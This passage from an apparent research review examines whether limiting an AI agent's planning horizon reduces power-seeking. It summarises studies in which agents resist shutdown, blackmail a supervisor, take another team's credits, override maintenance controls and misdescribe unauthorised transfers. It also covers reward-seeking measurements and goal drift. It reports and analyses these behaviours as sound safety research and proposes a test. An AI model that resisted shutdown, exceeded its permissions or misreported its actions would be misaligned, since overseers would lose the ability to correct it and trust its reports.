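The camera case most closely resembles avoiding shutdown, because the agent blocks the camera to disable the mechanism that would have stopped it, which lets it keep earning reward. But the agent learned to do this for one reward in one small grid, and nobody tested whether it would disable cameras elsewhere.

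The theorem applies to power-seeking much better than the experiments do. Under the theorem, training gives the agent no reason to influence any later state, whether the agent would use that state to fool a test or to control a server. Acquiring power is a multi-step strategy, because it earns no reward unless the agent later uses the power. If training really ignores everything after the current step except the overseer's forecast, it doesn't reward seeking power that the overseer sees no use for.

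Myopic training leaves two gaps. First, the model may have learned from its training text that administrators set up accounts on the first day, and myopic training removes this habit only if it scores badly during training. Farquhar and colleagues similarly say that a model whose developers have given it a particular character might pursue hacks that reinforcement learning never encouraged. Second, an overseer may approve of the model gaining power.

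### The dispute over approval

Ngo made that second objection in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). An agent that earns approval for useful long-term strategies has a reason to pursue them, whatever its training horizon. A supervisor who judges actions by their long-term usefulness will reward gaining influence or resources if doing so would help with the task.

A result in the MONA paper strengthens the objection. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of behaving perfectly from then on, MONA produces an agent that is optimal for the original long-range task. They offer this as proof that MONA can be competitive. But if the optimal agent for that task would take control of every server in the company, so would the MONA agent. The earlier result that a changed reward can make a short-sighted agent act like a far-sighted one has the same implication.

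Approval is imperfect in practice, and the case for MONA depends on how it is imperfect. Suppose the migration agent requests an administrator account and explains that this will save forty commands. An overseer who cares only about speed would approve, while one who also cares about security would refuse or approve a more limited account. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward getting the account because the job finished sooner, without anyone having considered whether the agent should have it. MONA at least requires someone to consider that. I don't expect this to help much if the overseer sees only one command at a time, because a dozen reasonable requests can add up to a level of access that nobody would have granted at once.

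Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has defended training myopic models to imitate people instead of seeking their approval. At each step, training scores the model on how closely its action matches what a particular person, or a person with AI assistants, would have done. The model therefore gains nothing by persuading an overseer that an action is useful. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Xu and Hubinger add that a myopic imitator would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier. For example, it wouldn't give someone an unusually simple plan to make it easier to predict how that person will carry it out.

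They also list ways this could fail. Myopic training may not produce a model that thinks myopically, and nobody has a precise definition of thinking myopically. The people the model imitates plan for the long term, so a good enough imitation includes their planning. Separate myopic agents might also cooperate across time, each giving up something now because it reasons that similar agents in its position will choose as it does. Imitation avoids rewarding the model for persuading an overseer, but it makes safety depend on whom the model imitates and how accurately.

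### What next-token training ignores

Most of a language model's training is already myopic in one respect. In pretraining, the model reads text that people wrote and predicts each token from the tokens before it. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …,

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Whatever it predicts for the tenth token, the question about the eleventh follows the original text. A model that could steer a story towards endless repetition would find the rest easy to predict, but it gets no credit for steering, because its predictions never change the story. Some writers call this consequence-blindness.

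Pretraining limits a model's horizon only in some respects. Later losses affect the network's internal calculations at earlier tokens, so a model can learn to work out early what it will need later. This preparation happens inside the network and has no effect on the text. A model trained this way can also write a far-sighted plan, since the people it learned from wrote such plans, but pretraining doesn't reward it for bringing about the results that a plan describes.

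Reinforcement learning supplies that reward. The model now continues from its own output, its commands change what it sees next, and training credits them with what follows. A score given at the end of each short reply credits only that reply, while a score given at the end of a long job, as in the training of Zhu and colleagues' note-keeping agents, can credit actions across many sessions. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* concludes that reinforcement learning on long agentic tasks creates pressure towards instrumental power-seeking, and suggests that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good behaviour, might reduce it. The first claim follows from the arithmetic whenever power helps with the training tasks, but how strong the pressure is in practice is an empirical question.

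### Reward-seeking in successive versions of o3

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, provides some evidence on what reinforcement learning does to a model's aims. It examines whether a model does what its users and developers want, or whatever it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output. Ordinary tests can't separate the two when the grader rewards what the developers want.

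The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used documents instead of instructions in the prompt because a model might disbelieve a strange instruction or recognise it as a test. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

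The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, without safety training. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Averaged over 14 tests, the models also sided with the grader more as the run went on in matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

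The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The kind or amount of reinforcement learning may explain the difference, but neither experiment can show that.

The o3 comparison also does not isolate the effect of the training horizon, because the versions differ in how much reinforcement learning they had received. Højmark and colleagues did not compare models that had the same amount of training but different horizons.

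The connection with power-seeking depends on why a model seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means, for example to avoid modification or gain influence later, but their measure doesn't separate the two. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so copies of it generally don't share a goal and people can defend against it more easily than against an AI that schemes for the long term. It could still cause a loss of control once it became far more capable than people.

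If a model cares about its score on the current task for its own sake, the training horizon could limit how far into the future its goals extend. Power would be useful to it for ten minutes on a ten-minute task and for two weeks on a two-week job. This limit doesn't apply to a model that seeks reward in order to gain influence later, because its goals already extend beyond the period that training rewards.

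### Which habits training spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures responsible, and tests it on several training set-ups. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at first can come to dominate if the training is diverse enough.

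Both predictions concern the variety of training tasks, which a developer can change without changing the horizon. Acquiring access early also works in many environments, so varied training might lead agents to use this strategy more widely for the same reason, but only if the training horizon is long enough for the access to become useful.

In the investment example, suppose a share p of training runs begin with the acquisition. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, training strengthens or weakens that habit in proportion to p(1 − p) times the difference in credit between starting the acquisition and working.

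| Training horizon, in steps | Credit for starting the acquisition | Credit for working | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 12 | 14 | 12 | +2 |
| 100 | 190 | 100 | +90 |

In an example with invented numbers, where an agent can gain only by investing, training discourages the habit at a horizon of 8 steps and encourages it at 12. At 100 steps the pressure is 45 times as strong as at 12, so the habit would spread much faster if it started out equally rare. To test this relationship in language models, researchers would train copies of one model on the same long tasks with different training horizons, then count how often each copy acquires access it doesn't yet need.

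## Instrumental behaviour in tests of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to measure how often language-model agents take resources, access or extra running time against instructions. Their tests show which circumstances bring out this behaviour, but much less about how the planning horizon affects it, because in most of them the benefit comes within a few commands, soon enough for even a very short-sighted agent to consider it.

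### Seven jobs with a tempting shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues built *Instrumental Choices* from seven jobs that a company might give a remote assistant. Each job has an approved route and a shortcut. The agent learns about both from the policies, logs and tools it finds on the machine, and the prompt never suggests the shortcut.

| Job | Approved route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Get a ledger through an audit | Reconcile the entries and run the official checker | Move money out of a restricted reserve |
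| Cover a shortfall in a cloud budget | Scale services down and ask for an extension | Take another team's credits without finance approval |
| Submit a training job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request priority | Use an account with higher privileges |
| Roll out software during maintenance | Acknowledge the maintenance and pause | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run before a cost control ends it | Export the results and ask for more time | Disable the cost or shutdown controls |
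| Finish an analysis before the machine closes down | Ask for more time and submit with the official tool | Tamper with the shutdown controls |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Use the approved handover queue | Hide notes for future sessions |

Taking another team's credits and disabling shutdown controls are standard examples of instrumental convergence. For comparison, the researchers also included some shortcuts that are not standard examples.

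Each job comes in eight versions. In the baseline, the policy forbids the shortcut and the approved route works. The other versions add monitoring, make the policy vague, raise the stakes, permit the shortcut or block the approved route. Ten models attempted every version of every job three times in the same simple ReAct-style loop, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four models from Chinese developers. After each run, a program inspected the files and services and recorded separately whether the agent had finished the job and whether it had taken the shortcut.

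After two corrections by hand, the count was 86 runs with a shortcut, or 5.1%. The published total and differences imply these counts for each version:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 |
| Monitoring | 6 |
| Vague policy | 14 |
| Critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential language | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
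| Approved route blocked | 37 |

Blocking the approved route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Raising the stakes had almost no effect. When the policy permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it helped with the job and once if it didn't, so they were evidently responding to its usefulness and not just trying every tool they found.

The overall rate of 5.1% depends on which versions the researchers included. In 18 of the 86 cases the policy permitted the shortcut, and in another 14 it was vague. When the policy clearly prohibited the shortcut and the approved route worked, agents took the shortcut in only 17 of 840 runs, or 2.0%. A benchmark with more blocked routes would have produced a higher overall rate.

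Most of the cases came from two models and three jobs. Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they produced 66.3% of all cases. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took it, although 168 runs without a case are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. The three jobs were the cloud budget, the software rollout and the closing machine, which together account for 84.9% of the cases.

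Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues compare two runs of the cloud-budget job in which the approved route was blocked. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 both scaled services down and asked for an extension, but were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

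A small follow-up tested three simple measures on the two Gemini models, using the three jobs that had produced the most cases. When the approved route was blocked and nothing else changed, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report obstacles, a specific rule in the prompt and an official way to report an obstacle each reduced this to 4 of 18. Filing the official report counted as finishing the job, so the agent no longer had to choose between breaking a rule and failing. But one agent filed the report only after it had overridden the maintenance controls and completed the rollout.

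Some agents also misdescribed what they had done. For example, Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer a "finance-approved credit transfer". The researchers don't take such statements as proof of deliberate deception. They found only 11 transcripts in which a model clearly suspected a test, though a model can suspect one without mentioning it.

### A benefit only a few commands away

In the cloud-budget job, a single command moves the credits and immediately removes the shortfall, so an agent that plans only two commands ahead would take the full benefit into account. Most of the other shortcuts work almost as quickly, and no run could exceed 160 messages. This kind of instrumental behaviour needs very little foresight, so limiting the planning horizon would probably have prevented few of these cases.

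The order of events supports the same conclusion. A review of the 86 cases by three AI models, followed by a further check, confirmed that the agent took a shortcut to get the job done in 83. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the approved route first. It usually met an obstacle and then looked for a way past it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against the user, but they list short objectives and the lack of long-running memory among the benchmark's limitations.

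A shorter horizon could even have made some cases more likely, because a short-sighted agent ignores penalties that come later. GLM-5.1, for example, left the finance department to deal with the transfer after the job was over.

In the support-desk job, by contrast, hidden notes help mainly in later sessions. It is one of four jobs that together produced only 13 of the 86 cases. The horizon hypothesis would predict this, but the comparison is very weak evidence because the jobs also differ in their tools, their rules and how easily an agent can find the shortcut.

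### Resistance to shutdown

Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would run a script that switched the model off. A model counted as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

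Clearer instructions reduced the resistance more in some models than in others. When the prompt told models to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs after the researchers added that it should comply even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

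In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) describe how Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test to find out why models resist shutdown. The team counted a model as complying only if its very next action was to request the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 1,000 attempts under each condition.

| Condition | Complied at once |
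|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the maths problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the maths problems | 100% |

Gemini complied with the shutdown in 7% of attempts, but not all of the other 93% were sabotage. It often tried to submit its answers early or save its results, which also counted as not complying. Its reasoning referred to finishing the maths or keeping its progress, and sometimes to the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle. With the two clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all of their 500 attempts.

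Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. The user had asked for two incompatible things, and the model had to guess which mattered more. They don't rule out a mild preference for staying on, and they don't claim that their instructions would work in other settings. Schlatter and colleagues' clarified prompts worked less well, even when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them in their own version of the test.

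A commenter under the post objected that obeying a clear instruction doesn't show an absence of instrumental reasoning. The model may reason that staying on would help with its task but give priority to the instruction. The commenter expects such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models with more reinforcement learning on long tasks. A reply distinguished a narrow motive, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, from a general tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The test fits the narrow motive but gives little evidence for or against the general tendency.

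This distinction affects whether a short horizon could reduce resistance to shutdown. An agent with the narrow motive has no reason to resist a shutdown that comes after its task, just as an agent with a fixed end date loses nothing by stopping on that date. None of the three models resisted such a shutdown, though a model that simply follows instructions would not resist either. A general tendency to resist could be a habit from training, in which case it might persist however short the agent's horizon is.

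The original test couldn't show any effect of the horizon because the shutdown was one command away. Even an agent that looked only ten commands ahead would lose most of the work it expected to do. To separate short-sighted from far-sighted agents, the researchers would have had to announce the shutdown well in advance and let the agents prevent it only at the beginning.

### How much depends on the scenario

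In more dramatic scenarios, models have behaved in ways that are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reported that most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail when given no explicit goal, even when the replacement system had the same goals as the model. Some wrote in their reasoning that self-preservation was critical, while others wrote that the claim about the replacement might be false.

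Hopman and colleagues (2026) looked for similar motives in more realistic settings, where models could try to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect a goal from change. In that work, scheming means covertly pursuing a misaligned goal that the prompt didn't supply. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, it was rare under realistic conditions but highly sensitive to prompt text that encouraged the model to act as an independent agent. *Instrumental Choices* also counts shortcuts that a model takes openly to do its assigned job, so its 5.1% is not comparable with a scheming rate.

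Avoiding shutdown may not be the strongest motive for misconduct in language-model agents. *The Shadow Self* (2026) tested 21 agents on scenarios with different motives for misconduct, and found less misconduct when the motive was to resist shutdown (15.8% and 17.3% on its two measures) than when it was to save time or effort. One suggested reason is that safety training names self-preservation explicitly, so models recognise it more easily. If so, agents may have learned to avoid the best-known examples of power-seeking while still taking a colleague's credits to meet a deadline.

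### Do longer runs make an agent more coherent?

An agent needs a stable goal to carry out an acquisition that takes hundreds of steps. If agents pursued their goals more consistently the longer they worked, long runs would be dangerous even for models that rarely misbehave in short tests. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by examining whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways.

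They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error due to variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

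For a single software test, incoherence is the fraction of runs, p, in which the agent's code passes. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Dividing the variance by the total error gives p. An agent that fails every time has an incoherence of 0, and one that fails once in ten runs has an incoherence of 0.9.

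Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need longer reasoning, which might have explained the rise, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

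Giving models larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models had more room to correct themselves. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence, but an agent working on a real server usually can't undo its commands and average over several attempts.

Larger models weren't always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate the steps of an optimisation program. As the networks got larger, they learned the right objective faster than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

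Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A critic writing as RobertM replies in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model with a tiny error, nearly all of it variance, could still be extremely good at achieving its goals. The software example supports this, since the agent that passes nine times out of ten has the higher incoherence. A response from the researchers' side accepted that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

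*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions that paper's comparison of attempts at the same question. A long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the answers from longer attempts would vary more because of the question, regardless of which model answered it.

The main difficulty in applying the measure to power-seeking is that it compares separate runs. An agent might steal a password in one run, disable a monitor in another and copy its weights in a third. Its errors would vary a great deal between runs, but it may pursue its aim persistently within each one. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had no serious mismatch between the training objective and what the designers wanted. They expect systematic error to dominate where there is such a mismatch, which is the usual worry about power-seeking agents.

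Some evidence also suggests that agents act more safely later in an interaction. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the internal states of several open models, including Qwen3-4B. These states initially clustered in a region associated with unsafe actions, then moved towards a safe region as interaction depth rose from 0 to 20. A short test could therefore overstate some risks as well as miss others.

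### Goal drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured whether an agent keeps its assigned goal within a single long run. The agent manages a simulated investment fund and is told either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each stock serves only one goal, so the agent's trades show which goal it is following. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and scored drift from 0 to 1.

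In one setting, emails and news stories pushed the agent towards the opposite of its assigned goal. When the goal was stated plainly, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the lower-emissions goal. An instruction to pursue only the assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift.

Another setting comes closer to instrumental convergence. The agent's final goal is to cut emissions, but it first has to make money to do so. Once the fund is large enough, the agent should sell the polluting stocks and buy clean ones. Arike and colleagues varied the money-making phase from 2 to 64 steps, and the agents generally drifted more after longer phases.

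GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. But in the hardest version, which had messages in favour of profit and 64 steps of making money, it failed to sell many of the polluting stocks it already held, and its score for this was 0.72.

Arike and colleagues changed the test in several ways to find out why the agents drifted. When they replaced the money-making phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the stocks but cleared the record of earlier trades, drift no longer increased with the length of the phase. The most likely explanation is that the agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour.

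An agent can therefore keep pursuing an instrumental aim after it has stopped being useful, even without any foresight. The agent goes on making money because its record is full of examples of making money. A short planning horizon wouldn't prevent this, but clearing the record might. This habit resembles those learned in training, except that it forms within a single run.

Newer models drift much less, at least under pressure from messages. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund experiment with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, which showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The older GPT-4o mini did drift, and when each newer model took over one of its runs, several continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in every version of the experiment.

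Models in these runs often identified the right goal but failed to act on it fully. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, some invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. In another test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the goal in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the record, after 15 steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting switched to the new one.

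An agent's behaviour late in a long run depends on the model and on what the record contains, including the work of earlier agents, so a longer run does not by itself make an agent more single-minded. Greater steadiness also has risks as well as benefits. Menon and colleagues point out that difficulty holding one goal over a long context currently limits deceptive agents too, and that an agent without this weakness might also be harder to correct.

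### What a direct test would need

No known experiment varies an agent's planning horizon and measures its instrumental behaviour, though one may exist. Several come close. *CEO-Bench* (2026) shortened a company simulation from 500 days to 50 and told agents to maximise cash over the shorter period, but reported only the cash balance, which every model reduced. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared planning one step at a time with planning the whole task, but measured accuracy and token use rather than instrumental behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues counted misconduct at different horizons, but these were training horizons for a small grid agent. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, nobody controlled how far ahead the agents planned.

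Longer tests of agents' aims are also scarce. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses dividing a long objective into smaller ones and having agents periodically check their own direction. None of the literature it cites includes a benchmark that tests whether either method preserves an objective over hours or days.

A direct test should offer the same advantage at two distances. In the database job, suppose a forbidden password takes four commands to obtain and doubles the agent's speed on the difficult tables. By the earlier formula, it is worth obtaining when the planning horizon exceeds d + 4, where d is the number of commands until the difficult tables begin. Placing those tables 4 or 40 commands away gives thresholds of 8 and 44, which leads to these predictions:

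| Planning horizon | Difficult tables 4 commands away | Difficult tables 40 commands away |
|---|---|---|
| 20 commands | Obtains the password | Does not obtain it |
| 60 commands | Obtains the password | Obtains the password |

Real agents would only tend to follow this pattern, because many would refuse to take the password anyway. The hypothesis predicts that shortening the horizon reduces theft mainly when the benefit is far away. If the short-horizon agents stole less in both columns, they might just be less capable or more cautious.

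The moving horizon complicates the right-hand column. An agent that looks 20 commands ahead has a reason to take the password once the difficult tables are fewer than 16 commands away. The researchers could make the password available only during the first few commands, or they could test the theory more precisely by leaving it available and recording when each agent tries to take it.

The horizon setting also has to change what the agent considers. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) found that language models wrote out deep searches through possible moves, but that shallow search best explained the moves they chose. Telling a model to look 60 commands ahead might therefore lengthen its plan without changing its decision. A formula that scores only the next 20 or 60 commands, with no terminal value, would control the horizon much better than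 an instruction.

A harmless option would show whether the limit on the horizon works. The agent could be allowed to write a script that takes four commands to write and saves as much time as stealing the password. If agents with a horizon of 20 commands write the script when the difficult tables are 40 commands away, they are either looking further ahead than intended or following a habit. If they ignore both the script and the password, the short horizon has prevented useful preparation as well as theft.

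The experiment should vary the replanning interval and the memory separately, because either could lead an agent to the password whatever its horizon. Two horizons, two replanning intervals, and notes that the scaffold either keeps or clears give eight kinds of agent to compare. Clearing the notes should leave the server unchanged, as Arike and colleagues left the portfolio unchanged, so that the agent loses its record but keeps its progress.

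The agents also have to be about equally good at the job. A short-sighted agent that gets stuck on the first table never reaches the point where it could take the password, so its good behaviour would be as uninformative as that of Heath's agents, which never hacked but also rarely did their job. The researchers could start every agent from the same saved state, just before the choice, and first check that all of them complete the job equally often when there is no password to take. They should also keep the rest of the scaffold the same, since *CEO-Bench* found that changing it greatly altered agents' behaviour.

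Lastly, the prompt has to forbid the password clearly and explain what to do if the agent can't finish without it. Otherwise, a difference between agents might reflect how they interpret an ambiguous instruction, as in the shutdown tests.

### How many runs it would take

Rare behaviour takes many runs to measure. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% significance level, each arm (each group of runs under one condition) needs about

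7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The table shows how many it would take to detect a halving from different starting rates.

| Rate with the long horizon | Rate with the short horizon | Runs per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9%, as in the *Instrumental Choices* baseline | 0.95% | About 2,400 |
| 5.1%, as in the whole benchmark | 2.55% | About 880 |
| 17.6%, as with the approved route blocked | 8.8% | About 230 |
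| 20% | 10% | About 200 |

Testing agents in situations where they misbehave fairly often would therefore take far fewer resources. One way to create such situations is to block the approved route. The models must also misbehave sometimes, or a reduction could not be seen, so GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have been poor choices for these jobs.

Testing whether the horizon matters more for distant benefits takes more runs than comparing two rates. Suppose agents take the password in 20% of runs under three of the four combinations in the predictions table, and in 10% when the horizon is short and the benefit is distant. Detecting this pattern takes about 450 runs per combination, or 1,800 in all. If the researchers only wanted the horizon's average effect across replanning intervals and memory settings, they could divide the same 1,800 runs evenly among those intervals and settings.

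These calculations treat every run as independent, but runs of the same model on the same job tend to be similar. If the two arms used different models or jobs, with 20 runs for each pairing of model and job and a correlation of 0.1 between runs in a pairing, the number of runs needed per arm would rise from 880 to about 2,550. Testing both horizons on every pairing avoids most of this increase. The test would still need many different jobs, because three jobs produced most of the cases in *Instrumental Choices* and the horizon might matter only in some jobs.

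Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues estimate that repeating their 1,680 runs would cost about $300. Even if each run in the new test cost ten times as much, 1,800 runs would cost about $3,200.

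## What is lost when plans look less far ahead

A limit on foresight that kept an agent from stealing passwords would also affect the rest of its work. In the 100-step investment example, the agent with H = 8 earned 100 units, while the one with H = 12 earned 190. The loss on real tasks depends on how often the benefits of good early choices come late, and on how well the agent can predict. To measure this loss, researchers have to vary how far ahead an agent looks without changing how often it replans.

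### Actions that close off a better path

A myopic trap is an action that scores well now but rules out a better plan. Suppose the migration agent needs disk space before it can copy anything. It can delete the old server's change log with one command, or compress the log with six. In the second week it will need the log to bring the copied tables up to date. Without the log, it would need 200 commands to copy the tables again. An agent that counts only the next ten commands has nine left for copying if it deletes the log and four if it compresses the log, so it deletes the log.

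An agent that misses an investment can often make it the next time it replans, but it can't recover a deleted log by replanning. Such traps can also make short foresight unsafe, because the agent ignores harm that comes after its planning horizon. For example, the company may have needed the log for other reasons.

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) study such traps with proofs and experiments. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who tested robot planners.) They argue that a language model reasoning step by step chooses greedily, meaning that it scores the actions available now and takes the best one.

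Their first proof shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the agent scores action A above action B. In the world they construct, neither action gives a reward at first. A leads to a state with no further reward, while B leads to a reward of M on the next step. The agent picks A and gets nothing, however large M is.

A wider search doesn't solve the problem. Beam search keeps several partial plans at once and drops those with the lowest scores so far. For a beam that holds eight plans, Wang and colleagues add nine decoy actions that score 1 and a good action that scores 0. After the first step, decoys fill the beam, so the search drops the good plan before reaching its reward. The same construction works against a beam of any width. Looking one step further helps, because an agent that adds the next step's reward to the first finds M and picks the right action.

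But these proofs allow the score to ignore the future entirely, and they don't show that a language model's scores do. A model that has read about many migrations might give "delete the log" a low score without planning ahead. If its scores were accurate enough, a step-by-step agent would need no lookahead, just as a one-step planner with an exact terminal value needs none.

### How much k steps of lookahead can miss

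Wang and colleagues also calculate what an agent can lose if it looks k steps ahead in an episode of H steps. (H here is the length of the whole episode, not the planning horizon.) The agent counts the rewards of its next k actions and treats all later rewards as zero. In some worlds, its total falls short of the best possible one by at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where R_max is the largest reward for any single step and the brackets mean rounding down.

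This result uses a world made of a series of forks. At each fork, both branches give no reward for k steps. On step k + 1, the good branch gives a reward of R_max and the bad one gives none, and then both lead to the next fork. The agent can't tell the branches apart, and its tie-breaking rule always picks the bad one.

The loss shrinks as k grows only because fewer forks fit in an episode when each one is longer. The agent can lose much more if it can't leave a bad branch. Suppose the good branch gives no reward for k steps and then R_max on every remaining step, while the bad branch never gives any. An agent that takes the bad branch at the start loses R_max × (H − k). The table gives both losses for an episode of 20 steps, in multiples of R_max.

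| Steps of lookahead (k) | Loss from a series of forks | Loss from one permanent trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 3 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 |

Each row describes a world built so that an agent with one particular horizon does badly, and an agent that looked one step further in that world would lose nothing. The bound is therefore a poor guide to typical losses. It does suggest that extra foresight may make no difference until the agent can see as far as the payoff, as in the investment example, where the agent starts to invest only when its horizon exceeds 10.

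### Graph questions and FLARE

Wang and colleagues tested how often agents fall into traps by having them answer questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links such as "directed by" or "born in" connect people, places and things. An agent asked where a film's director was born, for example, starts at the film and follows two links. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer and told it exactly where each link led, so it never had to predict the result of a move.

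The study compared four ways of choosing the next link. The single-step method took the link with the best immediate score. Beam search kept eight partial paths. Lookahead tried each link, followed it for two steps in all, and added up the scores. The fourth method was FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), which the study introduced.

FLARE works as follows:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions.
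2. The planner simulates 16 paths, each up to three steps long, spending more of them on actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
3. A language model compares the paths and rates each one as a whole.
4. The planner averages these ratings into the value of every action along the path, including the first.
5. The agent takes the first action with the highest value, and then starts again.

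The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly, averaged over two agent designs and four models (two Llama models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o). WebQSP questions mostly need one or two links and CWQ questions two to four, while GrailQA questions vary more. The last two columns show how often the agent chose a trap first and how often it still reached the answer after its first mistake.

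| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Trap chosen first | Recovery after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9% | 11.4% |
| Lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6% | 22.4% |
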